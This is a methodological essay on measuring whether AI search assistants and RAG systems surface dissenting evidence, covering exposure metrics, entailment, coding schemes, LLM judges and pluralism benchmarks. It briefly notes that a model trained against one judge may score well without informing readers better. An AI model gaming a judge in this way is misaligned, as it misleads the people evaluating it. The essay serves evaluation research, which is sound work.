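Expected exposure is the average attention an item receives when the same query runs many times. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) developed this measure for ordinary search in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*. They argue that equally relevant items should have equal expected exposure. A fixed ranking can't achieve this because one item always comes first, but a system that varies the order can on average.

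People give less attention to results further down a list. In *Towards Fair RAG*, Kim and Diaz (2025) adapted the exposure measure to language models by assuming that every document the model receives gets equal weight and the rest get none. A document's exposure is then the share of runs in which the system passes it to the model.

Let ε be the list of all documents' exposures and ε* the list of target exposures. The squared distance between them is:

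‖ε − ε*‖² = ‖ε‖² − 2(ε · ε*) + ‖ε*‖²

The term ‖ε‖² is the *disparity*, the sum of the squared exposures. It grows when exposure is concentrated on a few documents. The term ε · ε* is the sum of each document's exposure times its target, so it grows when exposure goes to documents with high targets. The last term depends only on the targets.

Suppose four pages about the supplement are equally useful, one of them is the null trial, and the model has room for two. The target for each page is 2/4 = 0.5.

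| How the system picks two pages | Exposure of the null trial | Exposure of each other page | Disparity | Squared distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking, trial in third place | 0 | 1, 1 and 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Two at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Two at random, but never the trial | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Always the trial, plus one other at random | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

Random selection halves the disparity of the fixed ranking, from 2 to 1. But the last two rows have the same disparity and the same distance from the target, even though one system always gives the model the trial and the other never does. An auditor who cares about a particular study should therefore report its exposure alongside the disparity.

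Like the standards discussed earlier, the target is a value judgement, but it also depends on what counts as useful. Kim and Diaz call a document useful if a model given only that document scores better against a reference answer than it does with no document. If the reference answer includes only the finding that the supplement helps, the null trial will probably lower the score and count as useless. If there are enough useful pages to fill the available space, the trial's target would then be zero, and a system that never retrieved it could get a perfect result. The reference answer therefore has to include the dissenting finding.

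The assumption of equal attention is also doubtful, because two documents with equal exposure can have quite different effects on the answer. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) varied which political or gender group supplied the document at each position and recorded which of two answers four open models chose. A weighted sum of the positions predicted the slant of the answers in 17 of 24 settings. The weights differed between models, and some were negative, meaning a document in that position shifted answers away from its own group.

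### From retrieval to use

To measure use, Kim and Diaz rely on an entailment model, a program that estimates whether one text supports another. They run it on each retrieved document and the finished answer. The *attribution rate* is the share of retrieved documents that entail the answer. A document's *attributed exposure* is the share of runs in which the system retrieves it and it entails the answer:

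εᵃ(d) = Σ P(ranking) × [1 if d entails the answer to that ranking, otherwise 0]

Here P(ranking) is the probability that the system produces a given ranking, and a document outside the retrieved set counts as 0. The disparity is again the sum of the squares.

In the earlier example, the system picks two of four pages at random. If the model uses two favourable pages whenever it receives them but never uses the null trial or the remaining page, the attributed exposures are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the disparity is 0.5. If the model instead used each page half the times it received it, all four exposures would be 0.25 and the disparity would be 0.25. Retrieval is equally fair and the attribution rate is 50% in both cases, so only attributed exposure reveals the difference. Reports of disparity should still include the attribution rate, because a model that ignored every document would have a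 disparity of 0.

Kim and Diaz combined three retrieval programs with four language models to make twelve RAG systems. The models, from the Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2 families, are old and small by current standards. They tested the systems on seven tasks from LaMP, a benchmark for tailoring text to a particular user, such as writing a headline in the style of a journalist's earlier work. For each question, they sampled 100 rankings and gave the model the top five documents from each. They repeated this with four levels of randomness.

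At the mildest level of randomness reported, average answer quality matched or beat that of the fixed ranking for all twelve systems on one task and for eight on another, though few of the gains were statistically significant. Nearly random selection lowered quality in most systems.

Fairer retrieval usually led the models to use the documents more evenly. But when many documents were only slightly useful, the models tended to rely on a few good ones, and sometimes used the documents less evenly than they were retrieved. Fairer retrieval also lowered the attribution rate. Getting the null trial into the model's input more often should therefore help, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer will reflect it.

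#### Groups of documents

*Who Benefits from RAG?* (Dehghan and McDonald, 2026) extended these measures to groups. Group exposure is the average number of documents from a group that the model receives, and group attribution is the average number that entail the answer. Group utility is the sum of how much each document in the group improves the answer when the model receives it alone. The paper converts each measure into a share across groups. An auditor could treat dissenting papers as a group. If two of the ten retrieved documents are dissenting, the group has 20% of exposure. If four of the ten entail the answer and none of those four is dissenting, the group has 0% of attribution.

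Their own groups were based on features of Wikipedia articles, such as age and popularity. They used 548 queries about cities, geography and military history, three retrieval programs, and two models (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B). The models wrote an article from its title, or a title from its article, and were scored on overlap with the real text.

Retrieval improved the average score but usually widened the gap between the best- and worst-served groups of topics. When Gemma wrote geography articles, the gap between popularity groups was 8.3 points without retrieval and 20.8 with a keyword-based retriever.

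Dehghan and McDonald also found that groups with more exposure or attribution sometimes had higher accuracy and sometimes lower. This is weak evidence in either direction, because each correlation is calculated from only the four groups in a category, and chance alone could easily reverse its sign.

### Why a dissenting paper can score zero

Both studies check whether a document entails the whole answer. This is reasonable for a headline but works badly for an answer that reports a disagreement. Suppose an assistant writes, "Most trials found that the supplement helps older people sleep. The largest trial found no effect." The paper on the largest trial supports only the second sentence, and a review of the favourable trials supports only the first, so neither entails the answer and both score 0. The attribution rate is therefore zero, even if the model took every word from these two documents.

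If the assistant leaves out the second sentence, the favourable review scores 1, so the method can give a one-sided answer a better attribution rate than a balanced one. Kim and Diaz mention in a footnote that they run one check per document, whereas some earlier work splits the answer into claims.

Splitting the answer solves the problem:

| | Favourable review | Null trial |
|---|---|---|
| Entails "Most trials found that it helps" | Yes | No |
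| Entails "The largest trial found no effect" | No | Yes |
| Entails the whole answer | No | No |

Each document now supports one claim out of two. Each claim has to be understandable on its own after the split, so "It had 1,200 participants" should become "The largest trial of the supplement had 1,200 participants". The auditor should also test combinations of documents, because a claim like "The evidence is mixed" follows from the two documents together but not from either alone. Claim-level scores show which sources support which statements, but the auditor still has to group the statements into viewpoints separately.

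### How "Answer Bubbles" scored commercial systems

*Answer Bubbles* scores answers from OpenAI and Google claim by claim. The researchers submitted 11,000 real Google searches, 1,000 in each of 11 topics, to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with and without web search. They also submitted them to Google and collected both AI Overviews and ordinary results. An Overview appeared for 57.8% of the searches.

To study how the answers used their sources, the researchers took 1,100 queries for GPT with search and 1,100 for Overviews. GPT-4o-mini split the answers into single facts, about 16 per answer. The researchers then downloaded the cited pages, cut them into passages of about 100 words, and used an entailment model to estimate the probability that each passage supported each fact. A source's average probability is its *coverage*, roughly the share of the answer's facts that it supports.

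They then applied two measures adapted from *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024). *Equal Coverage* shows how unevenly a single answer draws on its sources:

EC = (1/K) Σₖ |pₖ − p̄|

K is the number of cited sources, pₖ is the coverage of source k, and p̄ is the average coverage. If three sources have coverage of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.4 and EC is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2. A score of 0 means all sources have equal coverage.

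*Coverage Parity* shows whether certain types of source do consistently better or worse across many answers:

CP = (1/|A|) Σₐ |Dₐ|

Dₐ is the average of pₖ − p̄ for sources of type a, and |A| is the number of types. In Google's Overviews, D was +1.1 percentage points for sources with a positive tone, −1.0 for neutral ones and −13.8 for negative ones. CP is therefore (1.1 + 1.0 + 13.8) / 3 = 5.3 points. Since CP doesn't show which type loses out, the D values are more useful to an auditor:

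| Type of cited source | GPT with search | Google's AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 |
| Over 800 words | +3.9 | +4.6 |
| Negative tone | −3.7 (not significant) | −13.8 |
| Social media and forums | Rarely cited | −22.1 |
| Government | −4.2 | −3.5 |
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 |

Average coverage in Overviews was about 45%, so forum and social media pages, at 22 points below average, supported roughly half as many facts as a typical source. The method may explain part of this gap, because an entailment model struggles to match the opinions and personal stories in forum posts with a factual statement. Still, an Overview that lists a Reddit thread as a source may contain little of what people said there.

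The result for short pages is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that the systems favour pages with more text to extract. But a short page makes fewer statements, so it can probably support fewer of the answer's facts even if the model uses all of it. A short notice reporting the null trial might support only one of 16 facts and get a low score, even though the reader needs that fact.

Negative tone is also different from a negative result. The software scored the emotional tone of the words, and a paper reporting that a supplement has no effect is usually neutral in tone. The 13.8-point deficit therefore doesn't show that Overviews underuse null results. To test that, an auditor would have to classify sources by their findings and calculate D for each class.

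The study also reports that Overviews used their sources less evenly than GPT did, with an average EC of 0.177 compared with 0.164. This may simply reflect the number of sources, because EC is always 0 for an answer with one source and tends to rise as sources are added. Overviews had an average of 5.0 sources in this analysis and GPT had 2.7. If coverage varied equally among the sources of both systems, the difference in source numbers alone would make the EC of Overviews roughly 10% higher, slightly more than the 8% reported. A fair comparison would use answers with the same number of sources.

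#### The drop in hedging

The researchers also counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of the words in GPT's answers without search, 1.5% with search (40% lower) and 1.0% in Google's Overviews (60% lower). The 40% drop is better evidence about search because it compares the same model with and without it. Overviews come from a different model and may differ in style for other reasons.

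*Answer Bubbles* describes this as removing hedges while preserving the language of confidence. But words expressing certainty, such as "always" and "never", also became rarer, falling from 1.0% to 0.7% and 0.5%. They fell less steeply than tentative words, so the answers became more assertive only in relative terms. The paper compares systems with each other, not answers with their sources, so it can't show that an answer dropped a caveat from a page it cited. Word counts also miss disagreement stated without hedges, such as "The largest trial found no effect".

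The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The queries date from around 2018. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so the GPT results are weak evidence about current versions of ChatGPT. Nobody checked the split into facts or the entailment scores by hand. The researchers could not download some cited pages, such as those behind paywalls. This is a particular problem for an audit of scientific dissent because many trials appear in subscription journals. The D values are best used to decide what to check on current systems.

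### Removing a source to see what changes

Entailment shows only that a page could have supplied a claim. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) likewise distinguishes supporting a claim from causing it. The difference often doesn't matter for measuring what readers learn, because a reader who sees a null result in the answer learns it whether it came from a page or from the model's training. The difference does matter to an auditor who wants to know whether adding or removing a source would change the answer.

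The direct way to find out is to remove the source and generate the answer again. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual formula for a system whose probabilities are accessible:

score of page i = log P(answer | all pages) − log P(answer | all pages except i)

Suppose a model has a probability of 0.08 of writing "The largest trial found no effect" when it receives all the pages, and 0.02 when the trial is missing. The trial's score is log(0.08 / 0.02), or about 1.39. If the auditor can't see the probabilities, they can generate perhaps 20 answers with the trial and 20 without, then compare how many report its result. Both methods require the auditor to control the input, which is impossible with a live answer engine that runs its own search.

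Removal tests can miss a source's contribution when another source contains the same information. Suppose the model receives the null trial, a news article about it and a favourable review, and always reports the null result if it receives either the trial or the article. Removing only the trial or only the article changes nothing, so both score 0. *CUE-R* (2026) similarly found in experiments that removing two supporting documents together did far more damage than removing either one alone.

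The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging a page's contribution over all combinations of the other pages. In the example, the trial and the article each get half the credit and the review gets none. If the trial were the only source of the null result, it would get all the credit. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) makes the same point about documents in general, that duplicates get little credit and the only source for a rare question gets a lot. This makes the method suitable for auditing dissenting findings, which often appear in only one or two places.

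The drawback is the amount of computation, since ten pages have 1,024 possible combinations and 23 pages, the average that ChatGPT retrieved in the recordings, have more than eight million. *ContextCite* (2024) instead tries between 32 and 256 random combinations and fits a simple model that predicts the effect of removing each source. It can do this for individual statements, so an auditor could apply it only to the sentence about the null trial. *MaxShapley* (2025) needs even less computation because it scores only once how well each source supports each key point, then calculates Shapley values from those scores. But this again measures support, so it doesn't show whether the model used the source.

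#### Changing a fact instead of deleting a page

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests where claims come from by changing a number in the retrieved passages. For example, if every passage about the null trial said 1,350 participants instead of 1,200, an answer that said 1,350 must have used the passages, while one that still said 1,200 must have relied on the model's memory. The test works even when several passages contain the same fact, because the researchers change the number in all of them.

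The test covered six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from the model's memory rather than the passages. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as to claims from the passages, so checking whether a claim has a citation is almost no help in telling where it came from.

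These rates depend on the details of the test. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by a few years and 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century, perhaps because the false dates became less believable. An early version of the test changed the year in a passage but sometimes left the real one in its title. Correcting this roughly halved the rates.

Entailment models were no better than chance at telling claims from memory apart from claims from the passages. In the test on Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory matched the number in the passage they cited, yet they received higher entailment scores on average than the claims from the passages. This is a reason for caution about any study that relies on unchecked entailment scores, including *Answer Bubbles*. Such a model may fail to distinguish a trial with 1,200 participants from one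 with 120, so an auditor should check claims containing numbers by hand.

Removal tests did only slightly better. The usual measure is the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages, so 50% is no better than guessing. Removing one passage at a time reached 54% to 67%. Abbas and colleagues also ran *ContextCite* on one model, where it reached 51%. They explain that removing a passage shows how much it contributes to the likelihood of a claim, not whether the claim came from it. An auditor can still use removal tests to examine what would happen without a source, but not to prove that the source supplied a particular sentence.

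### Counting the words linked to a source

A much simpler approach is to count the words in the sentences that cite a source. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *GEO* for website owners who want to know how visible their sites are in AI answers. A source's *word share* is the number of words in sentences citing it, divided by the number of words in the answer. If a sentence cites several sources, its words are split equally among them.

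Because people are more likely to read the beginning of an answer, Aggarwal and colleagues also proposed a *position-weighted word share*, which multiplies each sentence's words by:

e^(−position / number of sentences)

Suppose an answer has four sentences of 20 words each, and one of them cites the null trial. The trial's plain share is 25% wherever that sentence appears. Its weighted share, rescaled so that all the shares add up to 100%, is 35% if the sentence comes first and 17% if it comes last.

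Even in an answer with 40 sentences, this weighting gives the last sentence 38% of the weight of the first. If the auditor weighted sentences by 1 divided by their position, as RADio does with ranked articles, the last sentence would get 2.5%. Aggarwal and colleagues base their choice on studies of clicks on search results, which don't show how far people read into an answer. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) still uses the measure as its main objective metric.

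Word share also depends on where the system puts its links. It includes all the words in a sentence that cites the null trial only for a background figure, but leaves out a sentence that reports the trial's result without a link. The measure therefore suits a publisher tracking visible credit better than an auditor checking whether readers can learn about the result.

*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* estimates how much an answer uses each page it cites, with an influence score from 0 to 1. The score combines how often and how early the answer cites the page, how many paragraphs cite it, and how similar its wording is to the answer's. ChatGPT cited an average of 6.9 pages per question, with an average influence of 0.27. Perplexity cited 16.4 pages and Google 12.1, but the average influence of their pages was only about 0.06. Among Chinese systems, Zhen and colleagues also found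 that Doubao used 22.3% of its citations in depth, compared with 7.8% for Tencent Yuanbao. A long list of sources is therefore weak evidence that an answer draws on many of them.

Like the similarity scores discussed earlier, the influence score doesn't reliably distinguish between opposite conclusions, so a page can get a high score even when the answer states the opposite of the page's findings.

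Website owners can also raise their word share without any new evidence. Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote pages and tested them with GPT-3.5, and found that adding quotations, statistics and references could increase a page's visibility by up to 40%. A company selling the supplement could edit its website like this to gain a larger share of the answer, which would shrink the null trial's share.

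## Measuring whether the answer states the dissenting view

Word share and attribution scores describe how an answer uses its sources, but not whether a reader could learn from it that the largest trial found no effect. To find that out, someone has to code the answer, which means reading it and recording the views it states. Coding gives *s* in the exposure formula, the share of answers that state the dissenting view.

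### Coding an answer

The coder should not know which system wrote the answer. They first split it into claims, each of which makes sense on its own, and match every claim to a view in the reference set or to none. They then give each view in the set one of four codes:

- *Absent*: no claim states the view.
- *Mentioned*: the answer states the view but tells the reader little or nothing about the evidence.
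- *Explained*: the answer also gives enough evidence for a reader to weigh the view, such as a trial's size.
- *Dismissed*: the answer states the view only to give a reason for rejecting it.

Finally, the coder records where the view first appears, how many words it gets, how hedged the wording is, and which people or studies the answer names in support. Here is an invented answer about the sleep supplement:

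> Yes, the supplement can help older people sleep. Several trials found that people fell asleep faster and woke less often. Most sleep specialists consider it worth trying. It may cause mild stomach upset. One trial found no effect, but it used a low dose. I suggest taking it an hour before bed, and asking your doctor first if you take other medicines.

| Claim | Match in the reference set |
|---|---|
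| The supplement can help older people sleep | Majority view |
| Several trials found that people fell asleep faster | Evidence for the majority view |
| Several trials found that people woke less often | Evidence for the majority view |
| Most sleep specialists consider the supplement worth trying | Support for the majority view |
| The supplement may cause mild stomach upset | None |
| One trial found no effect | Dissenting finding |
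| The trial that found no effect used a low dose | Objection to the dissenting finding |
| Advice on timing and other medicines | None |

The coder marks the majority view as *explained* and the dissenting finding as *dismissed*. The finding first appears after 33 of the answer's 60 words. Its sentence makes up 18% of the answer, and the five words that report the result make up 8%. The answer supports the majority view with "several trials" and "most sleep specialists", but it calls the dissenting evidence "one trial" and omits that this was the largest trial and that one specialist in five shares its conclusion. If the sentence had read "The largest trial, with 1,200 people, found no effect, and about one specialist in five doubts that it works", the coder would have marked the finding as *explained*.

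An answer can be right to dismiss a dissenting trial, so the coder should check whether the answer's objection is in the reference set. For example, if the answer says the trial used a low dose and it did, readers should know that, but if the model made it up, the answer misleads them about the one study that disagrees.

Suppose that out of 100 answers, 60 leave the finding out, 20 mention it, 12 explain it and 8 dismiss it. Then *s* is 40% if any statement counts, 32% if dismissals are excluded and 12% if only explanations count. The auditor should choose one of these as the main figure before collecting answers, and publish all four counts.

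Coarser schemes lose these distinctions. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) prompts a language model to label each answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The two versions of the supplement answer could get the same label, "both".

Software can do the splitting, but some of it discards material that an exposure audit needs. In *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026), a language model extracted opinions from answers to questions about values, and people who checked 398 samples found 98.2% of the extractions correct. The extractor deliberately leaves out factual statements and hedging. That suits a study of opinions, but an exposure audit that used it would miss statements like "One trial found no effect" and any loss of caution like the one reported in *Answer Bubbles*. The 98.2% also covers only what the model extracted, so it doesn't measure how much the model missed.

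In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) did measure omissions, comparing three prompts for splitting text into claims and having a language model grade about 6,000 examples. The simplest prompt missed an average of 0.06 relevant claims per three-sentence passage, and the one they chose missed 0.25. They preferred it because its claims were slightly more faithful to the text (4.69 out of 5, compared with 4.58), which is reasonable for a study of millions of claims. An auditor looking for a single sentence should probably use the prompt that misses the least.

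### Checking an automated judge

Coding thousands of answers by hand takes too long for most audits, so auditors often use a language model as a judge. To validate the judge, two people independently code a sample of answers, settle their disagreements and compare the result with the judge's codes. When few answers state the dissenting view, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the judge detects it.

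Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers state the null result. The judge detects it in 90% of those answers, and wrongly reports it in 4% of the rest:

| | Judge: stated | Judge: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually stated | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Actually absent | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

The judge labels 95.7% of answers correctly, but its labels give a rate of 8.3% when the true rate is 5%, and nearly half of the answers it flags don't contain the view. Labeling every answer "absent" would be correct 95% of the time. For common views, the same error rates cause an underestimate. If 60% of answers stated the view, the measured rate would be 55.6%. The errors also make differences between systems look smaller. If another system stated the view in 10% of answers, twice as often as this one, its measured rate would be 12.6%, only about one and a half times as high.

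If the auditor knows both error rates, they can correct the figure:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.083 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04) = 0.05. The detection rate is hard to estimate, because a random sample of 200 answers would contain only about ten that state the view. It is usually better for people to check every answer the judge flagged and a random sample of the others. If they confirm 45 of the 83 flagged answers and find the view in 1 of 200 sampled from the 917 unflagged ones, the estimate is 45 + 917/200, or about 50 answers. With only one such case in the sample, the judge could plausibly have missed as many as 25 answers, so an audit whose result is close to its target needs a larger sample.

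*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) reports that language models acting as judges tend to take sides on questions without a consensus. In scientific debates with mixed results, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections, they default to "no". A judge with this bias might treat a one-sided answer as complete. One way to test for it is to take 50 answers, add the dissenting sentence to some and delete it from others, and check whether the judge's code changes each time. The human-coded sample should also include answers from every system in the audit, because a judge that scores one system's style more highly would distort the ranking.

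### Benchmarks for the range of views in one answer

AI researchers call an answer Overton-pluralistic if it includes all the reasonable views on a question. The term comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society considers acceptable. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defined the idea, and in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues turned it into a test called OvertonBench.

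One study used 1,208 participants in the US and 60 questions about politics and values. For each of three questions, a participant wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. Software then grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, and a model's score is the average share of viewpoints its answers cover.

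A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. For example, participants formed six groups on gun control. An answer covering only the largest group (61% of people) and one small group (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33, without weights and 0.66 with them. The unweighted score is better for auditing minority views, because omitting a 5% view lowers the weighted score by only 0.05.

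After adjustment for differences between questions, the eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.42. Counting a viewpoint as covered when any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69. Larger groups felt slightly better represented, but the correlation between a group's size and its average rating was 0.25, so small groups were not the only ones left out.

The unweighted scores depend on some very small groups. About 60 people answered each question, and on a question about diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.25 for covering a group that made up 1.7% of participants, or one person. The benchmark also counts a view as reasonable if many people hold it, even without evidence, so a question about a medical treatment would need the stricter reference set described earlier. Asking a view's holders is still a useful method, and an auditor could ask specialists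 who doubt the supplement whether an answer represents their position fairly.

#### What the automated version shows

Because human studies are expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings for the 15 political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human scores and Gemini's. This is weaker evidence than it seems that Gemini could replace people in early tests, because each comparison replaced the human ratings of only one model and kept them for the other seven. Much of the agreement therefore came from ratings that both sets of scores shared.

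The rank correlation between the eight published judge scores and the eight human scores is only about 0.26. The judge's biggest error is on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it ranks first and people rank seventh. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.68. This comparison is rough, since each judge score comes from a separate calculation and the human scores are close together, but it suggests that the judge can't yet rank similar models reliably. The same caution applies to the benchmark's results for GPT-5.1 (0.33), Grok 4 (0.35) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.19), which come from the judge alone.

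#### Views from online discussions

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, collected viewpoints from about 1,200 Reddit threads. Their method, PLURALEVAL, splits the comments into separate claims and checks how many of those claims a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief. An auditor could test for this by adding "I've been taking it for a month and I think it works" to the supplement question and comparing the mention rates with and without that sentence.

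Peer reviewers of the paper by Mundada and colleagues asked for human checks of the claim matching and for evidence that higher scores match what people perceive as pluralism. The researchers replied that they had since checked the matching and that their findings held. One reviewer noted that most of the measures record whether a view is present on Reddit, not how common it is.

#### Coverage needs a second number

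A model can raise its coverage by listing as many views as possible. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that belong to the reference set. If the reference set contains four views and an answer gives three of them plus two others, coverage is 3/4 and validity is 3/5. Paraphrases of the same view must count as one view, or repetition would improve the score.

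Comparing overall proportions can hide an omission. Suppose people split 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers and a model splits 70%, 30% and 0%. A standard distance between the two distributions is only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the model never gives the answer that 10% of people chose.

*PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from arguments, acknowledges that deciding which views are valid remains the hard part. However, low coverage doesn't seem to be a fixed limit of the technology. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small models trained to cover human viewpoints scored best on existing tests of this kind. Auditors should use a different judge from the one used in training, since a model may learn to score well with one judge without informing readers any better.

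### Why similarity between answers is a poor test

An approach that takes fewer resources is to score how similar each answer is to a reference answer that includes the dissenting view. The software compares the two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and gives identical texts a score of 1. Opposite conclusions about the same subject can score as similar, as with the overviews from Baidu and Google.

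In an example from Wright and colleagues, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added have a similarity of 0.94. Replacing "information theory" with "quantum theory" instead gives about 0.81, so the software rates a direct contradiction as closer to the original than a claim about a different theory.

A missing caveat has even less effect in a longer answer. Suppose an assistant's answer matches a ten-sentence reference answer except that it omits the sentence about the null trial. If the software averages the sentence embeddings, and any two different sentences have a similarity of 0.6, the two answers have a similarity of 0.997. Reversing the sentence's meaning instead of omitting it could raise the score to 0.999. An answer that reports every view in different words could score much lower.

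Tests on real answers give similar results. As a comparison for their judge, Poole-Dayan and colleagues predicted how well represented a participant would feel by an answer, using that person's rating of the most similar other answer as the prediction. The average error was 0.72 points on the five-point scale, slightly worse than the 0.70 from averaging the person's other ratings.

An auditor can still use similarity to pick a few candidate sentences, then have a judge or a person decide whether any of them states the view. When Wright and colleagues looked for claims with the same meaning, 98.4% of the matches they found among the ten most similar claims were in the top six.

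### Counting distinct claims across many answers

Benchmarks like OvertonBench test one answer at a time. Wright and colleagues instead measured how many different claims a model makes about a topic when asked about it in many ways. The later version of their study, previously titled *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, covers 27 models released between 2022 and 2025. They used 155 topics, including nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall, and 200 prompts per topic, such as requests for an essay. They extracted 70 million claims from the 1.7 million responses.

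To group these claims, software compared each new claim with the most similar earlier ones. It put two claims in the same group only if each entailed the other, so "Shannon founded information theory" and its negation would go into different groups. A language model rated these groups 4.17 out of 5 for consistency, compared with 3.48 for groups based on similarity alone. But the entailment rule also left out more claims that belonged in a group, 13.8% of the ungrouped claims checked, compared with 0.4% for similarity alone.

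The researchers then calculated Hill–Shannon diversity, a measure that ecologists use for species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. Like the effective number of sources, D is the number of equally common groups that would give the same result. D gives more weight to rare groups than the effective number of sources does. If an assistant's claims about the supplement fall into three groups with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, D is 2.8.

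Sample size matters here too, because when a model's answers vary more, more of them must be collected before its rare claims appear. The researchers therefore estimated how complete each sample was, mainly from the share of claims that appeared only once. If 20 of 100 claims appear only once, the sample represents about 80% of what the model tends to say. The researchers then cut down the larger samples until the samples from all the models were equally complete.

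The top 40 Google results for each topic had an average diversity of 3,110, about 19% higher than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. The true gap is probably larger, because the search samples were less complete. Models that answered from memory averaged about 940, and giving them retrieved web pages added about 660. Diversity had also grown over time in most model families, and GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o.

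This is good evidence that retrieval widens the range of claims a model makes, and that older results about uniform AI answers may be out of date. It is weaker evidence of what any one reader learns. Few people read 40 web pages or send 200 prompts on one topic, so both figures describe what a large group of users might see together. Smaller models scored higher than large ones. The researchers attribute this to large models memorising more, but the index also counts false claims, so some of the extra variety may be mistakes.

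The index's main problem for an exposure audit is that it doesn't depend on the content of the claims. In the three-group example, suppose the 20% group consists of claims that the supplement is safe. If the assistant replaced all of those claims with "the largest trial found no effect", D would still be 2.8. If it added the null result as 5% of all its claims, D would rise to about 3.2, but it would rise just as much if that 5% were about the price. An auditor can use the index to compare the breadth of two systems' claims, but must look up the group containing the null result to learn whether anyone would see it.

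### What models say by default and what probing draws out

A model may be able to state a view that it almost never gives without being asked for it. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) calls the range of valid answers that ordinary prompts produce *accessible diversity*, and the range that determined probing produces *latent diversity*. Within a model, these correspond to exposure and availability, respectively.

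They asked ten models to name or write about a well-known person in one of six professions, using 36 prompts in all. When asked 100 times for a short article about a well-known physicist, Llama 4 chose Stephen Hawking every time. The researchers compared several ways of asking, with ten responses each:

| How the user asks | Average number of different valid names |
|---|---|
| The same question in ten new conversations | 2.9 |
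| The question in new conversations, excluding all earlier names | 7.8 |
| One conversation, asking each time for a different person | 8.2 |

The gap between accessible and latent diversity grows with more requests. When asked for an article about a chemist 100 times, GPT-5.2 wrote about the same person every time, but it produced 81 valid names when each request excluded the previous ones. The ratio of accessible to latent diversity was about 0.01. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's wording more random, hardly helped. Yao found that neither a higher temperature nor an instruction to consider diverse perspectives made much difference to the spread of opinions across repeated answers.

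An auditor can use the same design for a dissenting finding, although famous chemists are an easier case because nobody disputes that dozens of people qualify. Suppose 4 of 100 first answers about the supplement state the null result, and 50 of the 100 conversations include it after the neutral follow-up "What else has research found?". The ratio of the first count to the second is 0.08, so the system can often report the trial but rarely does unless the user asks a follow-up question. Only the 4% belongs in the exposure figure for people who ask once.

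If probing never produces the trial, the cause is less clear. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) notes that models may fail to encode less frequent views or may encode them without generating them, and even thorough probing can miss a view that is encoded. Probing can also lead a model to invent answers. Under repeated exclusion, 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5, which did worst on this measure, were invalid for the profession. The auditor therefore needs to check that any trial the model describes is the one in the reference set.

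Kirsten and colleagues also validated their automated judge by having two people label 100 outputs. The labelers agreed on 98, and after they discussed the other two, the judge matched their labels on all 100. That is reassuring for a simple task like extracting a name, but a perfect score on 100 cases is still compatible with an error rate of about 3%, which would be a serious problem when only 4% of answers state the view.

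### Retrieving more than one side

Assistants that search the web can also widen their answers by retrieving documents from different sides. Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, built a test from survey questions and debate websites, with a list of perspectives for each question. A language model judged whether each retrieved document contained a perspective. The retrieval programs they tested found documents covering every perspective for only 40% of the questions. The result is two years old and concerns contested opinions, but it suggests that software designed to find relevant pages doesn't reliably find opposing ones.

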